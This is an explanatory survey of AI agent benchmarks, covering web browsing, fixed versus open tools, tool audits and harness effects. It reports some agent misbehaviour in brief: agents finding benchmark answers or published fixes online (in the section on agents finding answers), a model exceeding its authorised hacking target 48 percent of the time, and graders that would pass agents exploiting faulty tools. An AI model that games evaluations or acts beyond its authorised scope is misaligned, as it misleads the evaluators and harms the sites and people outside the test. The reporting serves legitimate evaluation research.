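This took eight minutes. None of the steps is hard, but an agent that opens the wrong trial or reads the wrong row gets the wrong number. The grader compares only the final answer with the correct one, allowing for small differences in format.

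This question belongs to Level 1, the easiest of three. Level 2 questions usually take five to ten steps and a combination of tools. One shows a photo of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is from the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. The agent has to interpret the photo, look up the standard and do a calculation. Typing GAIA's questions into a search engine brought up the answer on the first page of results for 7 percent of Level 1 questions and for none of the harder ones.

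Searches can also fail, and a good agent tries again. For example, one question asks for the colour of the object that hides James Bond at the end of *Goldfinger*. GPT-4 searched for the object's colour, read a page about the ending, and then searched specifically for the parachute, which is orange and white.

Recovering from errors matters even more in longer tasks, and a test that requires one immediate answer can't measure it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse the logs of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks. On two of them, which involve scientific programming and reproducing published research, agents almost never finished without a failed tool call. Across the three benchmarks, agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that recovery caused the success, because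 errors may be easier to fix on easier tasks.

GAIA doesn't completely separate finding information from remembering it. Without any tools, GPT-4 still answered some questions that people had used a browser to answer, mostly because it remembered the facts. GAIA also only partly meets the first criterion, practical tasks, because it includes some puzzles, such as one about a Rubik's cube that has come apart. GAIA acknowledges that some questions sound unnatural because they include so much detail to ensure only one correct answer.

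### Finding facts and changing things

Unlike GAIA's questions, which are meant to be easy for people, the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, are meant to be hard for people too. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) explains that the facts are difficult to find but the answers are short and easy to check. A question might ask for a person who fits five descriptions, any one of which would turn up far too many people in a search. The agent has to come up with candidates and check each against all the clues. *BrowseComp-Plus* reports that GPT-5 averaged more than 20 searches per question. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a similar Korean benchmark, describes the work as forming queries, selecting and interpreting evidence, and combining it over several steps.

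An agent can get full marks on BrowseComp or GAIA without changing anything on the web. When designing GAIA, Mialon and colleagues left out tasks such as posting a comment or booking a meeting, partly because testing them on real sites could mean spamming the sites' owners.

Interactive benchmarks test this missing ability. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, contains working copies of 11 popular websites, including Airbnb, Amazon, Gmail and Uber, and 112 tasks to do on them. In one task, the user wants to spend two nights in December at the last place they stayed in London with a rating of at least 4.5 stars. The agent has to find the place, book it, and send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier stay.

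The grader for such a task compares the data the website stores in the browser before and after the run. Every value the task requires must match exactly. If the task also asks for information, a language model checks the agent's reply against a rubric, and the agent has to pass both checks.

Agents that can act can also fail in new ways. Kapoor and colleagues found agents using the wrong credit card to book a flight. In a pass rate, this counts the same as giving up without booking anything, although most customers would much prefer that the agent give up. To distinguish the two, evaluators have to examine the failures as well as count them.

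### Where the scores stand

BrowseComp has little room left for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, lists scores of 91.5 percent for that model, 90.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, which compiles published results, ranks a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents first with 92.2 percent, and its notes mention 93.3 percent for a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5. The top five entries in Steel.dev's ranking are within 1.8 points of one another, which gives a saturation index of about 0.93, in the "very high" range defined by Akhtar and colleagues.

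The highest possible score is unclear. Chen and colleagues had people check web evidence supporting the known answers to 1,005 of the questions, and the checkers could confirm only 830. At least some of the other 175 can still be answered, because GPT-6 Astra failed only about 108 of all 1,266 questions and so must have passed at least about 67 of those 175.

Tasks that require the agent to act leave more room for improvement. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, including partial credit. On AutomationBench, Zapier's test of business workflows, Astra scored 41.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 percent. The two models were only 1.1 points apart on BrowseComp, so a buyer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed a large difference in how well they handle workflows. These AutomationBench scores are not comparable with the higher ones from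 Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark.

Agents also seem to have some room for improvement on live websites. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80 percent of 100 tasks that involve navigating sites, filling in forms and handling files. The next model was 12 points behind. The run used Browser Use's own harness and cost $581.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | High score | Date |
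|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts online | 91.5% for one agent, 93.3% for several | 2026 |
| BU Bench | Completes tasks on live sites | 80.0% | 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline part | Operates a desktop computer | 72.6%, with partial credit | 2026 |
| AutomationBench | Carries out business workflows | 41.4% | 2026 |
| GAIA, public questions | Answers questions using several tools | 64.8% | 2025 |
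| REAL | Changes things on copies of websites | 41.1% | 2025 |

The last two scores are too old to show how much room for improvement those benchmarks still have. The GAIA score is for Claude Opus 4, from an earlier version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025), and the REAL score is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include BrowseComp but not GAIA. As with SWE-bench Pro, some of the apparent room for improvement on the newer, low-scoring benchmarks may turn out to be due to faulty tasks.

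### A 2025 study that chose benchmarks for coverage

No benchmark in the table covers all three tasks of finding information, acting on websites and repairing software. Soni and colleagues covered all three in June 2025 by testing their general-purpose agent on GAIA, SWE-bench Multimodal and The Agent Company.

OpenHands-Versa is built on OpenHands, a coding agent that already had a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a text-only browser. It adds web search, a way to read files such as PDFs and slides, and a browser that gives the model screenshots with every clickable element labelled. It also reviews its progress and plans again every ten steps. OpenHands-Versa used the same set-up on every benchmark. The table shows pass rates for both agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

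| Agent | GAIA | SWE-bench Multimodal | The Agent Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 37.2% | 31.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenHands-Versa | 51.2% | 31.3% | 30.9% |

The additions raised the agent's score by 14 points on GAIA but showed no benefit on SWE-bench Multimodal, so an evaluator who had run only the second benchmark would have missed the improvement. This is consistent with the agent's tool use. About 40 percent of its tool calls on GAIA were web searches, but it rarely searched on the other two benchmarks. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4, the agent scored 51.2, 34.4 and 33.1 percent on the three benchmarks.

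Soni and colleagues also argue that agents specialised for one benchmark fail on others. Their main example is OWL-roleplaying, a system in which separate agents plan, search and browse. It scored 58 percent on GAIA's public questions but completed only 4 percent of the tasks in The Agent Company, where OpenHands-Versa completed 33 percent.

The comparison is unfair to OWL, which ran on older models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. An early version of OpenHands with GPT-4o completed only 8.6 percent of the 175 tasks, which is about twice OWL's score but a difference of just eight tasks. The stronger evidence is that many specialised agents lacked the tools to attempt the other benchmarks.

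Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. General tool sets have also become common. Claude Opus 5's BrowseComp result, for example, comes from a single agent that can search, fetch pages and run code. But in later tests by Kapoor and colleagues, a specialised harness beat a general one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, so an agent that covers more kinds of work may still be somewhat less accurate on each.

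### Live sites, frozen copies and replicas

An evaluator who wants browsing has to decide what the agent will browse. Each option gives something up.

| | Realism | Repeatability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live websites | High, including obstacles such as CAPTCHAs | Low, because pages and search results change | Real orders, messages and form submissions |
| Frozen copies of pages | Real text, but the agent can only read it | High | None |
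| Self-hosted replicas | Working but simplified sites | High | Limited to the replica |

Live sites expose an agent to obstacles that designers of artificial tests tend to leave out. On one GAIA question, OpenHands-Versa could not get past the CAPTCHA on the Collins dictionary site. But live sites make results harder to reproduce. GAIA's question writers often specified the date of a page so that later edits wouldn't change the answer, and Mialon and colleagues still expected the benchmark to decay as information disappeared from the web. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) adds that an agent may get the same GAIA question right on one run and wrong on the next, partly because it retrieves live results.

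The search service also affects the score. OpenHands-Versa answered 57 percent of GAIA's public questions with Brave's search and 64 percent with Tavily's. Tavily supplies summaries written by a language model, so the agent often didn't need to open the pages, but it sometimes relied on a wrong summary. OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many models, compared search services on BrowseComp in August 2026. Its best result was 89.0 percent, for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search (95 percent confidence interval 86.2 to 91.3). That interval is wider than the gap between the top five models, so small differences between scores from live searches may have little to do with the models.

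Frozen copies of web pages remove this problem. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. To build it, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question and its answer, and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. The team then split each question into about seven simpler searches and added pages from the results as distractors.

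Chen and colleagues kept the documents fixed and changed only the search method. GPT-5 scored 55.9 percent with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1 percent with a newer one that compares meanings. GPT-4.1's score rose from 14.6 to 35.4 percent. On the live web, an evaluator might have attributed those gains to better models.

The frozen version may also be easier. It leaves out about a third of BrowseComp's questions, often because neither o3 nor the students could find complete evidence, and those may have been the hardest. The collection is also tiny compared with the web. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) tries to fix this with a collection of tens of millions of Wikipedia documents, but an agent that searches only Wikipedia never has to deal with an unreliable site.

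An agent can't book a room on a saved page, so tasks that change something need a replica of the site. *REAL* fixes all the prices, dates and messages, so every agent starts from the same state. Evaluators can also add slow connections and errors, which they can't do on someone else's site. But Garg and colleagues removed CAPTCHAs and logged the agent in beforehand, so an agent that books a room on the copy of Airbnb might never reach the booking page on the real one.

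Frozen copies and replicas of websites are better for ranking models because every model gets the same test. But an evaluator who needs to know whether an agent will work on real sites still has to run at least some tasks on them.

### When the agent finds the answers

Open web access also lets an agent find the benchmark's answers. In the logs for AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases where an agent had come across the correct answer in a research paper or in the benchmark's own data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. These cases probably didn't change the scores much, but nobody could have found them from the pass rate alone.

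The problem can be much bigger in coding. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, and the models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71 percent of the trials. Liu and Han threw out those runs and cut off the network except for the connection to the model. They lost little by doing this, since only eight of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks needed a public web service for grading. A browsing benchmark can't cut off the network, because it has to measure browsing.

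When the task is to look something up, it isn't always obvious what counts as cheating. One test is whether the page would exist if the task were new. The NIH would publish its trial record even if no one had written a GAIA question about it, so reading the record isn't cheating. But a company with a new bug won't find the fix on GitHub, and a customer with a new question won't find the answer in a benchmark's answer file, so an agent that uses either source is cheating.

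BrowseComp's age makes this worse. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* warns that its questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs. An agent that scores above 90 percent may therefore have found some answers ready-made or remembered them from training.

Keeping the answers private helps prevent agents from finding or memorizing them, and GAIA does this for 300 of its questions. OpenHands-Versa scored 64 percent on the public questions and 51 percent on the private ones. The private questions may be harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the agent found or remembered answers, but the private score is safer to use. Evaluators can also block sites known to host the answers, but copies keep appearing, so someone still has to check the logs for signs that the agent found one.

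### When the agent acts on a real site

Live access can also affect people outside the evaluation. For example, an agent could make a real booking for the wrong room during a test. Garg and colleagues built replicas partly because an agent on a live site may make payments or change data.

An agent may also do things it has no permission to do. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go outside the authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol on the live web could interfere with sites outside the test.

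Replicas prevent this harm, but they can also hide the behaviour that causes it. An evaluator who tests only on a replica without logins or CAPTCHAs may never see whether the agent tries to get around restrictions, and could wrongly conclude that it is safe to use on the live web. Designers could add realistic restrictions to their replicas and check whether the agent respects them.

For tasks that only require finding information, evaluators could let the agent read live pages but block it from submitting data. Most GAIA and BrowseComp tasks should still work, although some sites' search boxes would not. Tasks that require submitting data, such as booking a room, would still need a replica of the site.

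## What is gained and lost when a benchmark fixes the agent's tools?

Many benchmarks fix the agent's tools, just as a replica of a website fixes what the agent acts on. Fixed tools make agents easier to compare, but they take away decisions that an agent's developer would normally make, and bugs in the tools can affect the score.

### Four degrees of freedom

The strictest benchmarks fix both the list of tools and the code behind them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline whose databases an agent can reach only through a set of Python functions. Of the airline's 13 functions, six change the database, such as `book_reservation`, five look something up, one does arithmetic, and one transfers the customer to a human. The agent's developer can't add a function or rewrite an existing one. The 2025 successor, *τ²-bench*, works the same way and adds a telephone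 company.

Some browsing benchmarks restrict the agent less. WebArena, whose tasks run on self-hosted websites, gives the agent a fixed set of browser actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. These work on any page, so the benchmark's designers don't decide in advance which operations a particular task needs.

Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line on an isolated computer, where it can run any program or write its own. The benchmark comes with Terminus 2, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes as a reference agent that works with any model. Terminus 2 sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). Developers can use a different harness instead. *TerminalWorld* (2026) says this kind of access integrates tools more tightly because agents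 can run arbitrary commands and see the results directly.

GAIA leaves the choice of tools entirely to the developer. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) gave its agent five tools: web search, a page reader, code execution, image analysis and audio parsing. On GAIA2, which simulates a digital assistant's apps, the agent worked with a catalogue of 101 tools, including one for adding a calendar event.

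Fixing the tools is different from fixing the environment. Every benchmark has to fix its environment as far as it can, because two agents that start with different flights or different code are doing different tasks. τ-bench's functions fix parts of both. They reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, which is an airline rule that every agent should face. But having separate functions for direct and one-stop flights is a choice about tools, and another developer might have combined them.

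### One booking with and without fixed tools

Suppose a silver member asks the airline's agent for the cheapest economy flight for two people, with five checked bags and no insurance, and wants to pay with a $250 travel certificate and a credit card. With τ-bench's functions, the run goes roughly like this:

1. Get the customer's ID and look up the profile, which shows the membership level and saved payment methods.
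2. Search for direct flights, then for one-stop flights, and compare. Say the cheapest costs $180 per person.
3. Work out the bags. Silver members get two free bags per economy passenger, so four are free and the fifth costs $50.
4. Add up the price. The total is 2 × $180 + $50 = $410, of which the certificate covers $250 and the card $160.
5. Collect the passengers' names and birth dates, list the details and get the customer's confirmation.
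6. Call `book_reservation`, filling in how many bags to charge for.

The function doesn't check the baggage allowance, so a mistake in step 3 produces a wrong booking. The grader compares the final database with the one correct result and fails the task.

If the developer has the same database and policy but can build the tools, they might write a function that reads the membership level, applies the baggage rule and returns the full price. The model would then not have to do steps 3 and 4.

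| Decision | With τ-bench's functions | With open access |
|---|---|---|
| How to find the cheapest flight | Call both search functions and compare | Write one database query, or build a combined search |
| Who works out the free bags | The model, from the written policy | The model, or code that applies the rule |
| How to catch a wrong booking | Rely on the checks already in the functions | Add more checks before the booking goes through |
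| What to do if no function fits | Transfer the customer to a human | Build a new function |
| What to ask the customer | The model decides | The model decides |

Only the last decision is the same in both columns. Open access also adds ways to fail. A badly written query could record a booking without reducing the number of free seats, or charge a card that the fixed function would have refused.

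### The case against fixed tools

The main objection to fixed tools, as the booking example shows, is that they hide the work of choosing and building tools. Researchers want to measure this skill, and Hu and colleagues list autonomous tool creation among the field's unresolved challenges. An agent can't demonstrate it on a benchmark that supplies every function. Mialon and colleagues add that a closed environment may test how well an assistant has learned particular APIs (the commands one program offers to others) rather than how well it would do in the real world.

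Fixed tools also rule out good solutions. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures on τ-bench's shop tasks, they attributed 55 percent to wrong details or information. In one case, a customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent failed to find the only match in the inventory. A developer could fix that with a simple search filter, but τ-bench doesn't allow one.

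For the same reason, a benchmark with fixed tools can't compare agents that differ mainly in their tools. GPT-4 Turbo solved more SWE-bench tasks with SWE-agent's tools than with a plain command line, and researchers could measure this difference only because SWE-bench doesn't prescribe the tools.

A fixed interface can exclude a model for reasons unrelated to its ability. In *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues could not test Gemini's built-in tool calling because Gemini's software could not read the format of their tool descriptions. A developer who controlled the tools would probably have reformatted the descriptions.

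### What an audit of the tools found

The last objection is that the tools may not work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, September 2026) checked 34 tools, drawn from four benchmarks, that are supposed to change data.

For most of these tools they wrote a contract, a list of checkable statements based on the tool's documented behavior. Software then called the tool in a fresh copy of the environment and compared the data before and after. Where they could, they also traced which tasks' grades depend on the affected data. MedAgentBench did not fit this setup, so they read its code by hand.

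One contract covers `refuel_data`, a τ²-bench function that adds mobile data to a phone line. Its documentation says that the line must be active, but the code that would enforce this is switched off. When the software called the function on a suspended line, the function added 40 GB and billed the customer $80.

The audit confirmed seven faulty tools:

| Benchmark | Tool | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Writing to a patient's record | Reports success but writes nothing |
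| τ²-bench | `refuel_data` | Adds data to a suspended line |
| τ²-bench | `cancel_reservation` | Doesn't release the seats |
| AgentDojo | `update_scheduled_transaction` | Can't switch off a recurring payment |
| AgentDojo | `reserve_car_rental` | Doesn't save the end time |
| AgentDojo | `invite_user_to_slack` | Never uses the email address |
| MM-ToolSandbox | `venmo_social` | Ignores the requested sort order |

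The MedAgentBench fault matters most. Its designers chose not to carry out writes and said so in their paper, but the tool returns a success message for each one. The grader relies on that message and never checks the patient's record. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0 to 71 percent across 12 models, therefore measure how often a model sent the right request, which is still worth knowing. But an agent that reads the record back to check its work will find that nothing has changed, and may conclude that it made a mistake.

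For τ²-bench, the audit found no sign that the faults had changed any published result. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers either fault. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs that trigger the `refuel_data` fault by suspending the line before adding data and reactivating it afterwards. The grader passed all 1,120 with the faulty function and failed all 1,120 with a repaired one. So the grader would pass an agent that exploits the fault, but nobody knows how often agents do this. Errors in the tasks may be a bigger concern. *MAD-OPD* (2026) mentions a release of τ²-bench with more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks, so anyone comparing scores should check which version they come from.

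Two of the benchmarks were already known to have faults when they entered the audit, so seven out of 34 is not an estimate of how common such faults are. AgentDojo is the only benchmark where Bellibatlu and colleagues went on to check every tool that changes data, and at least five of those 25 tools did not match their descriptions. The true number could be higher, since their software missed most of the bugs they planted to test it.

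Letting developers write their own tools would solve only part of this problem. A developer with access to AgentDojo's data could write a function that does switch off a recurring payment. But a new tool for MedAgentBench would send its requests to the same simulated record system, and the writes would still not be saved.

### The case for fixed tools

Many deployed agents have a fixed interface, so testing them with a fixed list of functions is realistic. A bank, for example, is unlikely to let its customer-service agent write its own database queries, and the company that supplies the agent may have little say over the bank's systems. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers customer-management software, prioritizes controlled and reproducible testing of such structured tools.

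Fixed tools also make results easier to repeat. *T1-Bench* (2026) tests agents on searching, booking and cancelling, with tools and data that stay the same between runs. In *BekchiAI* (2026), every agent imports its tools from one shared library, so that the tools behave consistently and anyone can test them separately. A shared library also partly answers the complaint about bugs, because auditing and repairing it once helps every developer who uses it.

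*AstaBench* argues that shared tools also help explain why one agent beats another. Its standard search tools cover the same papers for every agent and can exclude those published after a set date, so new publications don't change the results.

When a benchmark fixes the agent's tools, researchers can vary one thing at a time. Yao and colleagues removed each company's policy from GPT-4o's instructions but kept its tools the same. The pass rate fell from 33 to 11 percent on the airline tasks, but only from 61 to 57 percent on the shop's tasks. GPT-4o had apparently handled most of the shop's requests by common sense, which a single score for each company would not have shown.

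*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used fixed tools to separate reasoning from communication. In its telephone company test, the simulated customer also has tools, 30 functions for operating a phone, such as switching airplane mode on or off. The agent can't call these functions and has to talk the customer through the repair. In a second version of the test, the agent controlled everything itself, and pass rates were around 20 percentage points higher. Both versions had the same functions, so the difference comes from having to guide someone else.

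Giving the simulated customer fixed tools also seems to have made it more reliable. It made errors in 16 percent of the telephone conversations, compared with 40 percent of those in τ-bench's shop, although the two settings differ in other ways. The models in both studies are old, but the same comparisons would work with current ones.

Fixed tools can help limit an agent's side effects, but most of this protection comes from the sealed environment. An agent with 13 functions for a simulated airline can't cancel anyone's real flight, mainly because the airline is simulated. Terminal-Bench gives agents a full command line and still keeps them on an isolated computer.

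### When is each side right?

What a benchmark gains or loses by fixing the tools depends mainly on who controls them in real use. Developers of coding agents, research assistants and general assistants choose the tools themselves, and buyers pay for them as part of the product, so fixed tools would leave out much of what buyers want to compare. By contrast, a company that needs an agent to work with its existing booking system supplies the tools itself. It can use a benchmark with similar functions, but running the agent on a test copy of its own system is better.

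Researchers comparing models should usually keep the tools the same, along with the rest of the harness. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues ran 14 models on τ-bench's airline tasks in a single harness. An evaluator judging whether a model is dangerous has more reason to leave the choice of tools open.

A ranking can also include both agents that use the provided tools and agents that use their own, and label them. AstaBench labels an agent "standard" if it uses only the provided tools, "custom interface" if it keeps the standard search but may add tools of its own, and "fully custom" if it replaces the search as well. Of the 22 kinds of agent in its 2025 results, only two were standard and 12 were fully custom. A fully custom agent had the best overall score, 53 percent, and a simple standard agent running GPT-5 came second with 44 percent. Someone choosing a research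 assistant can compare all the agents, while a researcher comparing models can limit the comparison to the standard ones. But the labels don't show why one custom agent beats another.

### Letting the agent choose from many tools

Some newer benchmarks still supply the tools but make the agent choose from a large collection. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting agents to tools. Connecting 10 agents to 50 tools could take 500 connectors without a common standard, but only 60 with MCP, because each agent and each tool needs just one.

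Guo and colleagues started with 369 MCP servers, programs that each offer one or more tools. Three people spent seven days selecting those that were stable, worked with text and did not need to store anything between tasks. That left 33 servers with 188 tools, for which they wrote 600 requests. Some requests need one tool, while others need several in sequence from different servers. The agent can use any tools, and a language model compares its final answer with a reference answer.

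This tests whether an agent can find the right tools among many, which τ-bench's 13 functions hardly test. GPT-4o completed 47 percent of the simplest requests but only 9 percent of those that required a sequence of calls across servers. However, the selection removed a lot of practical work. A booking system has to store its bookings, so a task like the airline example would not fit. The agent's developer also still can't improve a poor tool.

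*DeepAgent* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on two versions of the same benchmarks, which gives a rough measure of how much a ready-made list of tools helps. In one version, the agent gets the tools the task requires. In the other, it has to search for them in collections of tens to more than ten thousand tools. It describes the tool it wants, and the system returns those with the most similar descriptions. The table shows success rates with the tools given and then with search, for Li and colleagues' own agent and for GPT-4o in a simple harness.

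| Benchmark | DeepAgent | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 69% → 64% | 52% → 41% |
| API-Bank | 75% → 24% | 79% → 18% |
| TMDB | 89% → 55% | 77% → 35% |
| Spotify | 75% → 51% | 47% → 18% |
| ToolHop | 51% → 41% | 40% → 24% |

Both agents scored lower on every benchmark when they had to search for tools, and on API-Bank their ranking reversed. A benchmark that supplies the right tools can therefore make an agent look much more capable than it would be without that help. The drop reflects both the model's choices and the search, since an agent can't succeed if the search never returns the tool it needs.

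On ToolBench, however, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded more often when it had to search for tools (55 percent) than when it didn't (41 percent). Its score for following the expected series of tool calls fell from 65 to 21 percent, so it was evidently completing tasks in ways the designers had not planned. This supports the complaint that a fixed list of tools can rule out good solutions.

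### Making the agent build the tools

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, because its task is to build a customer-service agent. The agent under test acts as the developer. It receives a company's records, a menu of about 20 models, a budget for running costs and sometimes an unfinished program to take over. In some tasks it can also question a simulated client who has information missing from the records. The finished agent then has to serve simulated customers on tasks that the developer agent never saw.

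ττ-bench keeps the tools and the environment apart. All the company's data sits behind an API that the developer agent can't change, but it decides which tools to build on top, whether a few broad ones or many narrow ones. It could, for instance, build the pricing function from the booking example.

The score is

S = max(0, r − p), with p = max(0, c ÷ b − 1),

where r is the average result on the hidden tasks, c is the average cost per conversation and b is the budget. If the finished agent passes 60 percent of the tasks but costs 10 percent more than the budget, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. One developer agent submitted a product that passed 49 percent of its tests at three times the budget, so it scored zero.

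The best developer agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, scored 23.9 percent. Reference agents scored 82.2 percent, but one of the benchmark's authors built them with a model's help and full knowledge of the requirements, so an ordinary human developer might do worse. Banking accounts for 35 of the 53 tasks and is the hardest part. Claude Code scored 5.9 percent there and 48 to 73 percent in the other three businesses.

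Some of the failures would not have appeared with fixed tools. The API delivered search results one page at a time, and no developer agent noticed that there were more pages. Every developer agent noticed when the API reported a timeout for a booking that had gone through, but some built agents that told customers the booking had failed or tried to book again. The developer agents that reported the problem to the client learned how to handle it.

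The developer agents also rarely explored different designs, and 92 percent of the agents they built were a single model calling tools in a loop. In one experiment on the telephone company, Shi and colleagues raised the score from 31 to 67 percent by adding a one-line hint to sort requests by purpose and review tool calls. The developer agent could therefore build a better design but had not done so without the hint.

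A low score on ττ-bench doesn't necessarily mean an agent is bad at building tools. Much of the shortfall in banking came from developer agents not reading the records. Each one opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest. The results also don't include any GPT-6 model, and they are based on one attempt per task because a full run with Claude Opus 5 costs about $3,000.

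## How much do the tools and harness around a model change its score?

Letting developers choose their own tools makes agents harder to compare, so it is worth doing only if tools and harnesses make a real difference to scores. Some published figures suggest that the difference is large. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of SWE-bench Pro in Scale AI's standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models in the standard harness.

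Those figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, not from a controlled experiment. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which six harnesses, each paired with the same eight models, were given 106 tasks. NanoBot averaged 76.2 and OpenClaw 52.4, a span of 23.8 points. These scores are not pass rates, because they include a language model's ratings of how well each agent worked, but NanoBot still led by 21.6 points on task completion alone.

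A later version of Harness-Bench, with 300 tasks, ten models and seven harnesses, gave a very different ranking. With GPT-5.6 Sol on the general tasks, OpenClaw scored highest (73.1) and NanoBot lowest (66.5), and NanoBot came last with six of the ten models. The tasks, models and harness software had all changed, so this doesn't refute the first result, but it does suggest that even a large lead for one harness may not last.

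### Reruns as a yardstick

An agent's score varies from run to run, so in October 2026 Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness changes the score more than rerunning the same harness does.

Liu and Han compared three harnesses for coding agents. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never shortens the record of the run. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, give the model longer instructions, and summarise the record when it grows too long. Liu and Han ran seven models in all three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators had estimated would each take a programmer more than an hour. They also ran four of the models on the other 447 usable tasks. They reran every model at least once with nothing changed, and reran five of them in all three harnesses.

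On the 45 hard tasks, each harness did best with some of the models, and the harnesses' averages over all seven models were within 1.5 points of one another. The larger set allows a more precise comparison. The table gives the difference in pass rate between each pair of harnesses, in percentage points.

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
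|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

For eight of these twelve differences, the 90 percent confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the interval lies within 2 points of zero.

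Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. On the hard tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13 percent of outcomes, and so did changing the harness. Changing the model changed 26 percent. They did not find tasks that suited one harness over another. In 12 cases, exactly one of two harnesses passed a task in each of two runs. The same harness passed both times in five cases, and a different one passed each time in seven, about what chance would give.

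Tools made little difference to a strong model either. Claude Opus 5's result on the hard tasks changed by at most one task when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, or used a release from a year earlier. SWE-agent's tools had helped GPT-4 Turbo much more in 2024. Stronger models may depend less on their tools, although 45 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

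There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended that way, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, however, OpenCode did better, solving 27 of 45 in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with that model.

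Costs varied more than pass rates. The next table shows the average cost of one attempt at a hard task, from each harness's first run.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 |
| HY4-Preview | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as OpenCode in the first run and 4 times as much in the second. Over both runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that chance could easily produce.

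The cost of a run depends on how many steps the model takes and how much text the harness sends at each one. That text includes the growing record of the run, along with fixed instructions and tool descriptions. The fixed part came to about 16,600 tokens (pieces of words) in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. mini-SWE-agent still isn't always the cheapest, because a model may need more steps with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it processed more text in mini-SWE-agent.

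### How a comparison can exaggerate the harness

An evaluator must write an adapter, the code that connects a harness to the benchmark, for each harness. A bad adapter can greatly lower a good harness's score. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) measured this on 350 software repair tasks with the model GLM 5.1. The agent solved 19.3 percent of tasks with a bare adapter and 71.2 percent with a full one, mostly because the grader could not apply 69.1 percent of the changes submitted through the bare adapter. The full adapter collects the agent's edits directly from the repository, so the format of the harness's final answer doesn't matter.

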